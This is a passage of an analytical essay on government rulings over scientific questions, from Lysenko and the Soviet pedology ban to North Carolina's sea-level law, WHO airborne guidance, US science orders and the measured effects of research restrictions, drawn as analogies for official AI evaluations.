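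The evidence that Lysenko caused the Soviet famines is weaker. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, when he was a rising agronomist with one fashionable technique. Collectivisation, grain seizures and drought had damaged farming before he had any general authority over it. The postwar famine, which killed about two million, also came before the 1948 session. Both famines helped Lysenko by making officials readier to believe him.

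Lysenko damaged agriculture in other ways. Farms wasted labour on vernalisation, and geneticists could not openly do the breeding work that might have helped. He also denied that viruses reduced potato yields, though they did (Soyfer 2001). His ideas are more strongly linked to famine in China, where officials of the Great Leap Forward had farms sow far too densely, partly because of his theory that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Most historians still attribute the famine of 1959–61 more to grain seizures and the communes.

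The reversal was slow. In 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise Lysenko's ideas about species, and after Stalin's death in 1953 scientists and farm workers sent letters of complaint to the authorities. More than 300 scientists signed an appeal against Lysenko in 1955, including the physicist Lev Landau and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, but he kept the favour of Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, and criticising him was still risky. Physics institutes gave geneticists laboratory space in 1956 and 1957.

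Lysenko lost his protection when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In 1965 a commission inspected his experimental farm and published a damaging report, and he lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics. Genetics returned to the curriculum. But the followers of Lysenko whom the ruling against genetics had promoted still held chairs and went on training students, and the chairman of the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 until 1978.

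### The ban on mental tests

The Soviet ban on pedology is the closest historical precedent for a government outlawing an evaluation method. Pedology was an attempt to combine psychology, medicine and education into a single science of childhood. In the 1920s and early 1930s Soviet schools employed pedologists to test pupils, and they sent many of those with low scores to special schools. On 4 July 1936, in a decree on "pedological perversions", the Central Committee called the tests and questionnaires pseudo-scientific and harmful. It abolished the pedologist's post in schools, withdrew the textbooks, stopped training colleges from teaching the subject and ordered most special-school pupils moved back to ordinary schools.

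The tests had real faults. Psychologists had adapted many of them from foreign tests, and the questions assumed familiarity with words, pictures and objects that a child in Moscow was more likely to know than a child in an Uzbek village. Children from peasant families and national minorities often scored badly for that reason. A low score could also be self-fulfilling, because a child moved to a special school would learn less there and do worse on the next test.

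Lev Vygotsky, a psychologist who worked in pedology himself, had pointed out a deeper problem with the tests. They measured what a child had already mastered, while schools wanted to know what the child could learn. In his example, two children working alone each solve problems typical of an eight-year-old. With a few hints, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test gives both the same mental age, although they are likely to learn at very different speeds. In AI evaluation terms, the test has poor construct validity for the decision it is used to make.

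A fairly accurate test can still send mostly the wrong children to special schools. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pupils need such a school, and a test identifies 16 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980. It then flags 114 pupils, of whom 98, or 86%, do not need the school. If those 114 take a second, independent test with the same error rates, it flags about 13 pupils who need the school and 10 who do not. The second test removes nearly nine-tenths of the wrong flags but misses about three more children who need help.

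The Central Committee could have forbidden schools to move a child based on a single test, or paid for better tests with norms for each region. Instead it banned the method, which probably did rescue many children from schools where they did not belong. But teachers and commissions of doctors and educators still had to decide which pupils needed special teaching. They could be wrong just as often, and without a standard test it was hard to compare one commission's judgements with another's.

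After the Party banned the tests, Soviet psychologists avoided standardised testing for decades. Vygotsky had died in 1934, and his writings, including his criticism of the tests, largely disappeared from circulation until 1956. The ban therefore cut short work that might have corrected the faults that had prompted it.

The Party's motives for condemning pedology are still in dispute. Raymond Bauer, in *The New Man in Soviet Psychology* (1952), connected the condemnation with a wider change in the official view of human beings. In the 1920s, Party writers treated people as products of their environment, which excused their failures. In the 1930s, the Party wanted citizens to take responsibility for their own conduct, and it blamed pedologists for attributing poor results to heredity and surroundings. On this reading, the tests' technical faults were real but secondary, and a more accurate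 test might have been rejected too.

### Kolmogorov and the peas

The dispute over genetics also produced an argument about how to read a test result. In Mendel's best-known experiments, self-pollinated hybrid peas produced offspring with the dominant form of a trait, such as yellow seed leaves, and the recessive form, such as green ones, in a ratio of about 3 to 1. The ratio describes an average. In a family of *n* plants the expected share of dominants is 3/4, and the standard deviation of that share, its typical distance from 3/4 by chance, is

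√(3/4 × 1/4 ÷ *n*)

If Mendel's 3:1 ratio is right, the share of dominants in a family of 100 plants has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, and roughly 95% of such families will have between 67 and 83 dominants. In a family of 12 plants the standard error is 12.5 points, so anywhere from 6 to 12 dominants is unsurprising.

In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva, a researcher on Lysenko's side, published the results of repeating some of Mendel's experiments. She concluded that the proportions varied too much to reflect any constant ratio. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov replied in 1940 with an analysis that Stark and Seneta reconstruct in *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism*. He calculated how many standard deviations each family's proportion lay from the 3/4 that Mendel's theory predicts. Chance alone should put about 32% of families more than one standard deviation away. In Ermolaeva's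 data, 33% of the 98 families recorded for seed-coat colour and 31% of those recorded for seed-leaf colour were that far away. She had taken these deviating families as evidence against Mendel, but his theory predicts almost exactly that many, and their absence would have been suspicious.

Kolmogorov then compared the whole distribution of deviations with the one that theory predicts, using a test he had published in 1933. The test measures the widest gap between the two distributions and gives the probability that chance would produce one at least as wide. He called the data "a new brilliant confirmation of Mendel's laws".

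His case was weaker than he made it sound. Stark and Seneta point out that his test assumes a quantity that can take any value, but plant counts are whole numbers, and in a small family a single plant changes the result a lot. Half the families in the seed-coat data had fewer than 12 plants, and one had only two. Some entries also look like mistakes. One family had 50 dominants and no recessives, which a true hybrid would produce less than once in a million times, so its parent was probably not a hybrid. When Stark and Seneta excluded this family and all those with fewer than 20 plants, chance alone would produce a fit as poor as the one they found about 9% of the time for seed coats and 11% for seed leaves. By the usual 5% standard, the data do not contradict Mendel, but they are not a brilliant confirmation.

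Lysenko simply repeated that no constant ratio existed, but Ernst Kolman, a party philosopher who had attacked mathematicians for years, gave a more reasonable reply. He noted that data may fit a theory without proving it, since they may fit other theories too. He also noticed that the seed-leaf families tended to fall slightly below Mendel's ratio, which Stark and Seneta confirm. In all these families combined, dominants made up 73.9% of the seeds rather than the expected 75%, a shortfall that chance could easily explain.

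Without political interference, scientists could have settled the matter with larger families and a different cross. If a grower crosses a hybrid with a recessive plant, Mendel's theory predicts an even split, with 40 to 60 dominants in 95% of families of 100. That range does not overlap with the 67 to 83 expected from self-pollination, so the cross would have been a new and fairly demanding test of the theory. But Lysenko's influence never depended on such results, and Kolmogorov's analysis did not reduce it. Vavilov was arrested the same year.

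### Statistics as a social science

After the August session, statisticians who had supported genetics also became targets. Vasilii Nemchinov, who had told the session that he could verify the chromosome theory with statistics, lost his posts as director of Moscow's main agricultural college and head of its statistics department. At a conference in Tashkent later that year, delegates censured him for following a foreign school that used statistics to judge other sciences. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein refused to cut a few pages on Mendel from the new edition of his textbook, and the state publisher abandoned the edition at the proof stage, as Sheynin (2004) records in *Probability and Statistics*, a collection of translated Soviet papers.

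The charge about an arbiter points to a risk for any authority, because a statistical test can embarrass whichever side its result contradicts, including the government. The regime had already faced this problem with the 1937 census, which revealed catastrophic population losses. Officials declared the census worthless and purged the agency that conducted it. Sheynin (1998), in *Statistics in the Soviet Epoch*, describes how the authorities arrested many statisticians from 1927 onward and had some shot, while their successors confined the subject to confirming Marxist political economy.

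In 1954 the Academy of Sciences, the ministry of higher education and the central statistical office held a national conference in Moscow to settle the definition of statistics. According to *「応用統計学」をめぐる論争とその背景*, Toshio Iwasaki's (岩崎) history of a later Soviet dispute over "applied statistics", the conference defined statistics as a social science that studies mass social phenomena under particular conditions. It classed mathematical statistics as a branch of mathematics and held that nobody should connect it with the general theory of statistics.

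The definition affected which tools people could use. Once economic statistics had become a separate subject, an economist who used probability to test an official claim was importing methods from outside. The definition also gave mathematicians a protected place for their own subject. Some Soviet writers had called the law of large numbers, the rule that averages become more stable as observations accumulate, senseless or pseudo-scientific.

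Kolmogorov's speech at the conference illustrates the compromise. He conceded that mathematics mattered least in the social sciences and criticised its abuse in "bourgeois" economics. He also rejected the idea of a universal theory of statistics, which Sheynin notes he had previously held. But he defended sampling, insurance, the design of telephone exchanges and the stocking of shops as proper uses of probability. Sheynin observes that he left out the study of population, a dangerous subject since the 1937 census. Iwasaki reports that a further debate in the late 1970s repeated the conclusions of 1954, so the settlement, which did not ban mathematical statistics, lasted more than 20 years.

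### Why physics largely escaped

Party philosophers attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist" in much the same language that Lysenko used about genes. Officials planned a session against both theories after the one on biology but called it off, and no ruling stopped laboratories from using the theories. The police did persecute physicists during the terror, shooting the theorist Matvei Bronstein in 1938 and holding Landau for a year.

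The usual explanation is the atomic bomb, and Borinskaya and colleagues accept it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway tells a story in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, warned the secret-police chief Lavrentii Beria that giving up relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb. The story comes from later recollections, so the wording may be legend. The timing fits, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

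The bomb project cannot fully explain why physics survived, because physics had also withstood ideological attacks in the 1930s, before the project existed. Loren Graham, in *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972), showed that some Soviet physicists, including Vladimir Fock, developed serious interpretations of quantum mechanics compatible with Marxism. This let officials accept the theory without backing down politically. But some geneticists had also argued that their science was soundly materialist, and the argument did not protect them.

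Another explanation is that Lysenko offered the government more food soon, which it badly wanted, while the critics of relativity had no rival theory that could help anyone build a better weapon. Genetics had practical value too, but its benefits took years to arrive, and a bad harvest has several possible causes, whereas it is obvious whether a bomb has exploded. The explanations fit together fairly well if the lack of a useful rival theory protected physics in the 1930s and the bomb stopped the session planned after 1948.

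Claims about AI safety are usually more like claims about harvests in this respect. A year without a disaster could mean that the official test works, that nobody tried to misuse the models, or that everyone was lucky. A bad test could therefore remain official for a long time without anyone falsifying a result.

### What the disasters leave out

The Soviet cases show how a ruling can help keep itself in force, but they are a poor guide to how often rulings go wrong, because historians seldom study uneventful ones. Suppose governments made 200 rulings on technical questions and ten ended in disaster, a rate of 5%. If historians wrote about nine of the disasters and ten of the 190 uneventful rulings, a reader would find 19 cases and might conclude that nearly half of all rulings end in disaster.

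Comparisons within the Soviet bloc help a little to separate the effects of the ruling from those of terror, because governments and institutions applied the 1948 doctrine with different force. Borinskaya and colleagues report that the doctrine found almost no scientific support in East Germany and lost ground in Hungary from 1953, but lasted in Romania until the mid-1960s. Inside the Soviet Union, the Academy of Sciences lost fewer staff than the universities, because its president, Vavilov's brother Sergei, publicly endorsed Lysenko and in exchange was allowed to run the purge internally. The damage therefore depended heavily on who carried out the ruling. But all these places had communist governments, so the comparisons are not evidence of what a similar ruling would do where critics can publish, sue or vote the government out.

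## Official rulings on science in democracies

Legislatures and agencies in democracies also rule on scientific questions. Republicans in North Carolina, Democrats in California, two Trump administrations and the World Health Organization (WHO) have made such rulings since 2012. Critics objected each time, but their objections took from a few weeks to nearly two years to have much effect.

### North Carolina's sea-level law

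In March 2010, a panel of 13 scientists and engineers advising North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission, which regulates building on the coast, recommended planning for a one-metre rise in sea level by 2100. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel's *North Carolina Sea-Level Rise Assessment Report* (2010) gives a likely range of 0.4 to 1.4 metres. The sea would rise 0.4 metres if it continued at 4.27 millimetres a year, the rate at the tide gauge the panel trusted most. The panel based its one-metre recommendation on work by the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, who had related the rate of sea-level rise to air temperature.

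NC-20, a group of coastal businesses and local officials, campaigned against the estimate. In *Denying sea-level rise*, Glass and Pilkey (2013) strongly criticise the group's science but agree that building rules based on a one-metre rise would have been very expensive for developers and homeowners.

In spring 2012, North Carolina legislators circulated a draft bill that would have set by law how the state projects sea level rise. Coastal Review's *Sea level rise debate may move to Raleigh* (2012) quotes its main clauses, which allowed officials to use only data from after 1900 and to extend past rates "linearly", but not to include "scenarios of accelerated rates". Local governments would have had to use the state's figures. Under the bill, the state would have planned for a rise of about 30 centimetres by 2100.

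Officials using this method could not have detected an acceleration. Imagine two seas that each rose 20 centimetres over the past century. One rose at a steady 2 millimetres a year, while the other began at 1 millimetre a year and sped up evenly to 3. The best straight line through either record has a slope of 2 millimetres a year, so the method forecasts another 18 centimetres over the next 90 years for both. If the second sea keeps speeding up at the same pace, by 0.02 millimetres a year each year, it will actually rise by

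3 × 90 + ½ × 0.02 × 90² = 351 millimetres

or 35 centimetres, nearly twice the forecast. The panel's global figures resemble the second sea: about 2 millimetres a year over the previous century, but about 3 over the latest 15 years. The cut-off at 1900 also removed some of the best local evidence that rates change. Peat deposits in the north of the state show the rise speeding up from 0.8 to 3.8 millimetres a year between 1879 and 1915.

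The legislators also had a point, because even the second sea in the example rises far less than a metre. To reach a metre in 90 years from the panel's starting rate, the rise would have to accelerate by about 0.15 millimetres a year each year, more than seven times as fast as in the example. The panel based its one-metre estimate on the relation between temperature and sea level. Legislators could reasonably ask how well that relation had been tested, but the draft would have stopped officials from using the answer.

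The Senate softened the text of the North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Study and Modify Certain Coastal Management Policies* (2012). Its version allowed the commission to use accelerated rates of sea-level rise only if they were "consistent with historic trends", and allowed universities to keep studying the question for other purposes. The Senate passed this version 35 to 12, and newspapers and television comedians mocked it. The House then rejected it 114 to 0, according to the Duke Chronicle's *NC House strikes down sea level bill* (2012).

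The law the North Carolina General Assembly finally enacted was milder than its reputation and contained no linear rule. It barred the commission from defining any rate of sea-level change for regulation before July 2016, let local governments set their own, and ordered a new scientific report comparing historical calculations with predictive models. Governor Beverly Perdue let the bill become law without her signature. ABC News' *New law in North Carolina bans latest scientific predictions of sea-level rise* quotes her reason, that local governments could still rely on their own studies.

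It is hard to tell how much the moratorium changed. The commission's chair, Robert Emory, said in Coastal Review's *Sea level rise debate brings curtain down* (2012) that the commission had never intended to adopt a rate for regulation, and it had already cut the forecasts from its draft policy before the debate reached the legislature. When the panel updated its report in 2015, the commission limited it to a 30-year horizon, as Coastal Review later reported. On a curve that reaches one metre after 90 years, the sea is about 7 centimetres above the straight-line forecast after 30 years and 62 centimetres above it after 90. The short horizon therefore left out most of the disagreement without banning any method. In February 2016 a state official told legislators that the commission had adopted no sea-level policies and was considering none (Knott, 2016, *2015 N.C. Sea Level Rise Assessment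 Report*).

Later evidence went partly against both sides. In its *2024 Sea Level Rise North Carolina Science Update* (2024), the science panel reported that tide gauges now show the acceleration scientists had expected. It forecast a rise of 30 to 43 centimetres between 2000 and 2050, so by mid-century the coast will probably see the rise that the first draft would have had the state plan for by 2100. But the panel now considers a rise of more than three feet by 2100 unlikely, though it cannot rule one out. The metre it once recommended is slightly more than three feet.

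### Public data as a condition of weight

On 6 January 2021, two weeks before Donald Trump's first term ended, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule requiring its staff to give more weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could obtain and reanalyse. The rule applied to studies the agency uses to estimate how much harm a given exposure does. Andrew Wheeler, the agency's head, argued that the public should be able to check the science behind expensive regulations. This is a serious argument, since an error in a confidential dataset may survive for decades.

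Critics replied that much of the best evidence on air pollution comes from health records that researchers had promised to keep confidential. In the Harvard Six Cities study (1993), Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. Industry groups demanded the data. Harvard instead gave access to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly. In 2000, that team put the difference at 28%.

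Outsiders had therefore checked the result without anyone publishing patient records. The final rule partly allowed for this kind of restricted access and let the EPA's head grant exemptions. But it still gave less weight to a sound study if its data had been lost or its participants had not agreed to share them.

Environmental groups sued in Montana over the EPA's rule favouring public data. The agency had called the rule a matter of internal procedure, partly so that it could take effect at once. On 27 January Judge Brian Morris held that it was substantive, because it changed how the agency judged evidence. That removed the rule's legal basis, and he struck it down on 1 February, 26 days after publication, at the new Biden administration's request. He did not decide whether agencies make better rules when they favour public data, so a later administration with better legal authority could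 try again.

### Doctors and the "contemporary scientific consensus"

California's Democratic legislature tried to restrict false claims directly. Under Assembly Bill 2098, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2022, the state medical board could discipline doctors who gave their patients misinformation about COVID-19. The bill defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". Its supporters worried about doctors who discouraged vaccination or recommended useless drugs. The bill didn't cover research or doctors' public statements, and the board could already punish negligent treatment.

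Five doctors challenged the law, and Judge William Shubb blocked its enforcement against them and other plaintiffs on 25 January 2023, less than four weeks after it took effect. He found it too vague for a doctor to know what it prohibited. It didn't specify whose agreement made a consensus or how much agreement was enough, and knowledge of the disease was changing quickly. Another federal judge had refused to block the same law a month earlier. The legislature repealed it from 1 January 2024, before the appeals court could settle the disagreement.

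A doctor could also have broken such a law by saying something true before it was widely accepted. California did not yet have the law in April 2020, but a doctor who told a patient then that COVID-19 spread through the air would have been contradicting the World Health Organization.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The WHO posted that sentence on Twitter on 28 March 2020, labelled as a fact. The organisation cannot bind its member states, but many health ministries follow its advice. Private companies also gave its statements weight. In April, the head of YouTube said the platform would remove content that contradicted WHO recommendations, though her examples were quack cures.

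Infection-control specialists believed that droplets wider than about 5 micrometres fell to the ground within a metre or two and that only smaller ones floated. But in still air a 5-micrometre droplet falls about 0.75 millimetres a second, so it takes 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres from a person's mouth, while a 100-micrometre droplet takes about six seconds. The dividing line should have been closer to 100 micrometres. Katherine Randall and colleagues, in *How did we get here* (2021), traced the mistake to confusing the dividing line with the size of particle that can reach deep into the lungs, which matters for tuberculosis.

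The WHO had practical reasons for caution. Hospitals used the term "airborne" for diseases like measles, which call for special isolation rooms and respirators, and respirators were scarce. The WHO could have reserved respirators for the most dangerous procedures and said that the route of infection was uncertain, but it presented a decision about scarce equipment as a fact about the virus.

Within a week, aerosol scientists asked the WHO to reconsider. In May the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described a choir practice at which one ill singer had probably infected 52 of the 60 others. Spread on that scale is hard to explain by large droplets alone. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. Days later, the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It didn't plainly call the virus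 airborne on its main public page until 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the original post. Its chief scientist at the time, Soumya Swaminathan, later said she regretted the delay.

Governments could act without waiting for the WHO. In March 2020, Japanese officials were already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Japan had relatively few deaths early in the pandemic, but it differed from other countries in too many ways for this to prove that the advice worked.

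### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump's second administration returned to the EPA's theme on 23 May 2025 with an order covering the whole executive branch. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), lists nine criteria, including reproducibility, openness about error and unbiased peer review. Its stated reasons are that public confidence in scientists has fallen and that most researchers believe science faces a reproducibility crisis. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, agreed in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that trust was lower than before the pandemic, but said it had begun to recover.

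Few scientists would object to the criteria themselves. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows, and describe the uncertainties. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* that the order tells agencies to consider dissenting views and protect the employees who hold them.

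Critics worry more about who applies the criteria. In each agency, a senior appointee runs the only process for handling alleged violations and can have scientific information "corrected". The appointee may consult scientists when setting up this process but does not have to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science Is Under Attack. But Scientists Are Speaking Up* (2026) argues that the resulting guidelines let appointees use flimsy pretexts to disallow research.

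The order also bars agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenario is "otherwise pertinent". One of its examples is a worst-case forecast for the North Atlantic right whale that officials used even though they thought it was very probably wrong. A federal appeals court had already overturned the officials' opinion based on that forecast. An unlikely scenario can still matter a great deal to someone building a sewage plant on a low coast, for the same reason that a regulator may hold back an AI model that is probably safe. An appointee could interpret "otherwise pertinent" to cover almost any such case or almost none.

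The order took effect quickly, and the White House science office issued its guidance within a month. Scientists will find the order hard to challenge directly because it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It applies to national-security work only as far as each agency head chooses, so it does not require the NSA to publish its test for AI models.

### Who decides on research grants

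The dispute over research money began when federal agencies terminated more than $900 million in grants to researchers at the University of California between January and July 2025, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Officials looked for unwanted subjects by searching applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The search was a very poor measure of political content. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled a project on how the diversity of leaves affects the diversity of aquatic insects.

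The researchers argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing them for their viewpoints. Lower courts restored almost all the grants, and on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The denial leaves a preliminary injunction in place but sets no national rule. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that another appeals court lifted an injunction against the same two presidential orders, and that researchers whose claims rest only on their grant contracts must go to a different court.

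On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft of more than 400 pages that would change how agencies award grants. Senior appointees would check grants against the president's priorities and could cancel them more easily. OMB said earlier programmes had wasted money and damaged public trust (Associated Press, *White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants*, 2026). An OMB spokesman said grants "were already politicized" (Nilsen and Freedman, *Researchers say this new Trump rule could destroy American science*, 2026). Elected governments have a legitimate say in which subjects the public pays for, but critics object that appointees without expertise would overrule scientists on individual projects, and that agencies could stop a study whose results they disliked.

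Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) puts the number of public comments at 164,000 or more, while Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) puts it at almost half a million. In September Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. But more than 100 organisations told Congress in November that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that four other agencies were trying to adopt parts of the draft.

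Commentators have compared these policies with Lysenko's. Crease (2025) draws the parallel in *Can we compare Donald Trump’s health chief to Soviet science boss*, but acknowledges that Stalin killed and imprisoned opponents, whereas the US government only defunds or fires them.

### A court for technical facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in the journal *Science* in 1967. By the time a presidential advisory task force worked out the details in 1976, people called it the science court. Each side in a technical dispute would appoint an expert advocate, who would list the factual claims that mattered. The opposing advocate could accept or contest each one. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would hear evidence and cross-examination on the contested claims. The panel would then publish what it thought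 was known and what remained uncertain, but would not recommend a policy.

Both main presidential candidates in 1976 spoke well of the idea of a science court, but no federal agency held the planned trial. Critics doubted that anyone could cleanly separate facts from values, and feared that an official finding would carry too much authority when scientists might soon revise it. The sea-level dispute in North Carolina illustrates the first problem. The two sides nearly agreed about the next 30 years but were far apart over 90, so whoever chose the period for a science court to rule on would have largely decided the case. That choice depends on how much people care about distant losses.

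Minnesota came closest to trying a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one to consider whether a high-voltage power line would endanger the farmers whose land it crossed. The farmers also wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line at all, and the parties never agreed on terms. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone, who studied the dispute, concluded that it was mainly about who should bear the burdens of the line, which better evidence on its health effects could not have settled.

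### What corrected the rulings

| Ruling | Who challenged it | How long it lasted | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's moratorium, 2012 | Scientists and the press | Almost four years | It expired |
| EPA data rule, 2021 | Environmental groups | 26 days | A court and a new administration |
| California's AB 2098, 2022 | Doctors | One year in force | An injunction, then repeal |
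| WHO statement, 2020 | Aerosol scientists | Almost 21 months | Published research |
| Gold standard order, 2025 | Scientific associations | Still in force | Nothing so far |

Courts acted fastest, but their rulings kept the scientific questions open without answering them. Judges found that the EPA had used the wrong legal power, that California's definition was too vague and that the grant terminations probably punished a viewpoint. Only published research corrected the science, and in the WHO's case that took most of the first two years of a pandemic.

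Rival authorities reduced the harm without needing the official body to admit a mistake first. Japan acted on its own reading of the evidence, and North Carolina's towns could set their own sea-level rates. In 2022 a later governor of the state, Roy Cooper, told agencies to account for sea-level rise in their rules for state buildings (WFAE, *Gov. Cooper orders update to rules for state buildings in flood areas*, 2022).

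Publicity worked best before a ruling was final. Ridicule led North Carolina to drop its linear rule within weeks, but the milder moratorium attracted less attention and ran its full term. Nobody had an obvious reason to sue over the moratorium either, since any harm from a lack of planning would mostly come decades later.

All these ways of correcting a ruling require someone who can see the ruling and has a reason to contest it. Environmental groups could challenge the EPA's rule because they could read it. Outsiders cannot read the NSA's classified threshold for AI models, and a developer whose dangerous model falls below it by mistake has no reason to complain.

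## Measured effects of restricting research

Economists and health researchers estimate the effect of a restriction by comparing the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the two fields match, and governments don't randomly choose which fields to restrict.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and they were controversial because they come from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay only for work on existing cell lines (self-renewing cultures). Scientists could still use private or state money to study newer lines, but a laboratory with both kinds of funding had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. Mouse cells had contaminated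 most of the approved lines, which made those lines less useful for developing treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list published in June 2001 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many papers by US and foreign authors cited these 16. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was a good comparison because American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998, the government placed no special limits on it, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two subjects.

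Suppose US authors write 80 papers on RNA interference for every 100 by foreign authors, and the ratio for stem cells used to be the same. If US authors now write only 33 stem-cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, their output is 33/80, or 41%, of the number expected from the comparison with RNA interference. The actual estimates also adjust for the age of each paper and the general growth of science. The ranges below follow from the standard errors that Furman and colleagues report.

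| Year | US output as a share of the prediction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 64% | 38% to 106% |
| 2000 | 89% | 58% to 136% |
| 2001 | 49% | 30% to 79% |
| 2002 | 43% | 28% to 65% |
| 2003 | 40% | 30% to 53% |
| 2004 | 67% | 49% to 91% |
| 2005 | 74% | 59% to 93% |
| 2006 | 66% | 48% to 90% |
| 2007 | 79% | 52% to 120% |

The decline in 2001 came too early for the August announcement to explain most of it, because a project takes roughly six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty. The NIH had invited grant applications in August 2000, under President Clinton, and the new administration froze them while it reviewed the policy. Uncertainty may also explain some of the shortfall in the following years. If so, a government can discourage research just by leaving scientists unsure what it will decide.

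The policy was also a restriction only compared with what scientists had expected. It gave this research its first federal grants, which came to about $24 million in 2005.

The low figure for 1999 could be chance, or the United States could already have been losing ground in stem cells. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, US output in 2002 and 2003 was 64% of the prediction rather than 41%, and the later shortfall disappeared. They distrust this comparison because frustrated scientists could switch to adult or animal cells. But switching would make the loss look larger, so it can't explain the smaller estimate. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect a wider American decline in stem-cell research, whether or not the policy contributed to it.

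The recovery is also uncertain. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant, but the best estimate was still 21%, and the range included a shortfall of nearly half. Citations to 16 papers can't show whether scientists would have started new lines of research.

At the 25 leading US universities, output fell by about 33% on average but almost fully recovered after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006.

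States, companies and charities responded to the federal limits by funding stem-cell research, but slowly. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limits increased stem-cell funding by prompting this response, but the first state grants arrived in December 2005, after the recovery had begun, and private donors favoured a few famous institutions. It is also unclear whether foreign laboratories made up the loss. Furman and colleagues estimate that worldwide output in 2002 and 2003 was 7% higher than the comparison with RNA interference predicts, with a range from 43% lower to about twice as high.

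### Gun violence after 1996

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause, known as the Dickey Amendment, did not forbid research. But *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) reports that it left officials and researchers unsure what they could study, and that funding fell significantly. A hostile congressman might see a study that found guns dangerous as advocacy. Congress later applied similar wording to other agencies, including the NIH.

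Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, compared gun violence with the 29 other causes among the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of each cause's federal research funding to the logarithm of its death rate, then did the same for publications. Based on the death rate from gun violence, the fitted lines predicted about $1.4 billion in research funding between 2004 and 2015 and 38,897 publications. Actual funding was $22 million, or 1.6% of the prediction, and there were 1,738 publications, or 4.5%.

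Stark and Shah give no margin of error for these percentages, but the gaps are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. Whether the amendment caused them is much less certain. The data begin eight years after Congress passed it, so they can't show whether gun research was already scarce beforehand. Falls received even less funding relative to their death rate than guns did, although Congress had passed no such amendment about falls. Injuries generally attract less research than diseases. A fairer comparison may be with road accidents and poisoning, which are also injuries, and gun violence had less funding and fewer publications than either.

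The Trace (2017) reported that critics objected to one of the study's highlighted comparisons. Guns killed about as many people as sepsis but received 0.7% as much research money. But sepsis is only one of the 30 causes, so the main estimate doesn't depend on it.

Comparing research before and after the amendment is a better way to measure its effect. Ladapo and colleagues compared publications about firearms and young people with those about other leading causes of death, before and after 1996. Stark and Shah report that publications on guns grew less than expected between 1991 and 2010. But American gun deaths fell sharply in the late 1990s, which may also have slowed research by making the subject seem less urgent. The amendment probably reduced gun research, but the 98% funding gap does not show by how much.

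In late 2019 Congress resumed dedicated funding for research on gun injuries but kept the clause. Lack of money and officials' caution had done more to prevent this research than the clause's wording, which had never made it impossible.

### Orthodoxy without a government

Researchers may neglect rival ideas even when no authority has ruled against them. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins largely because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

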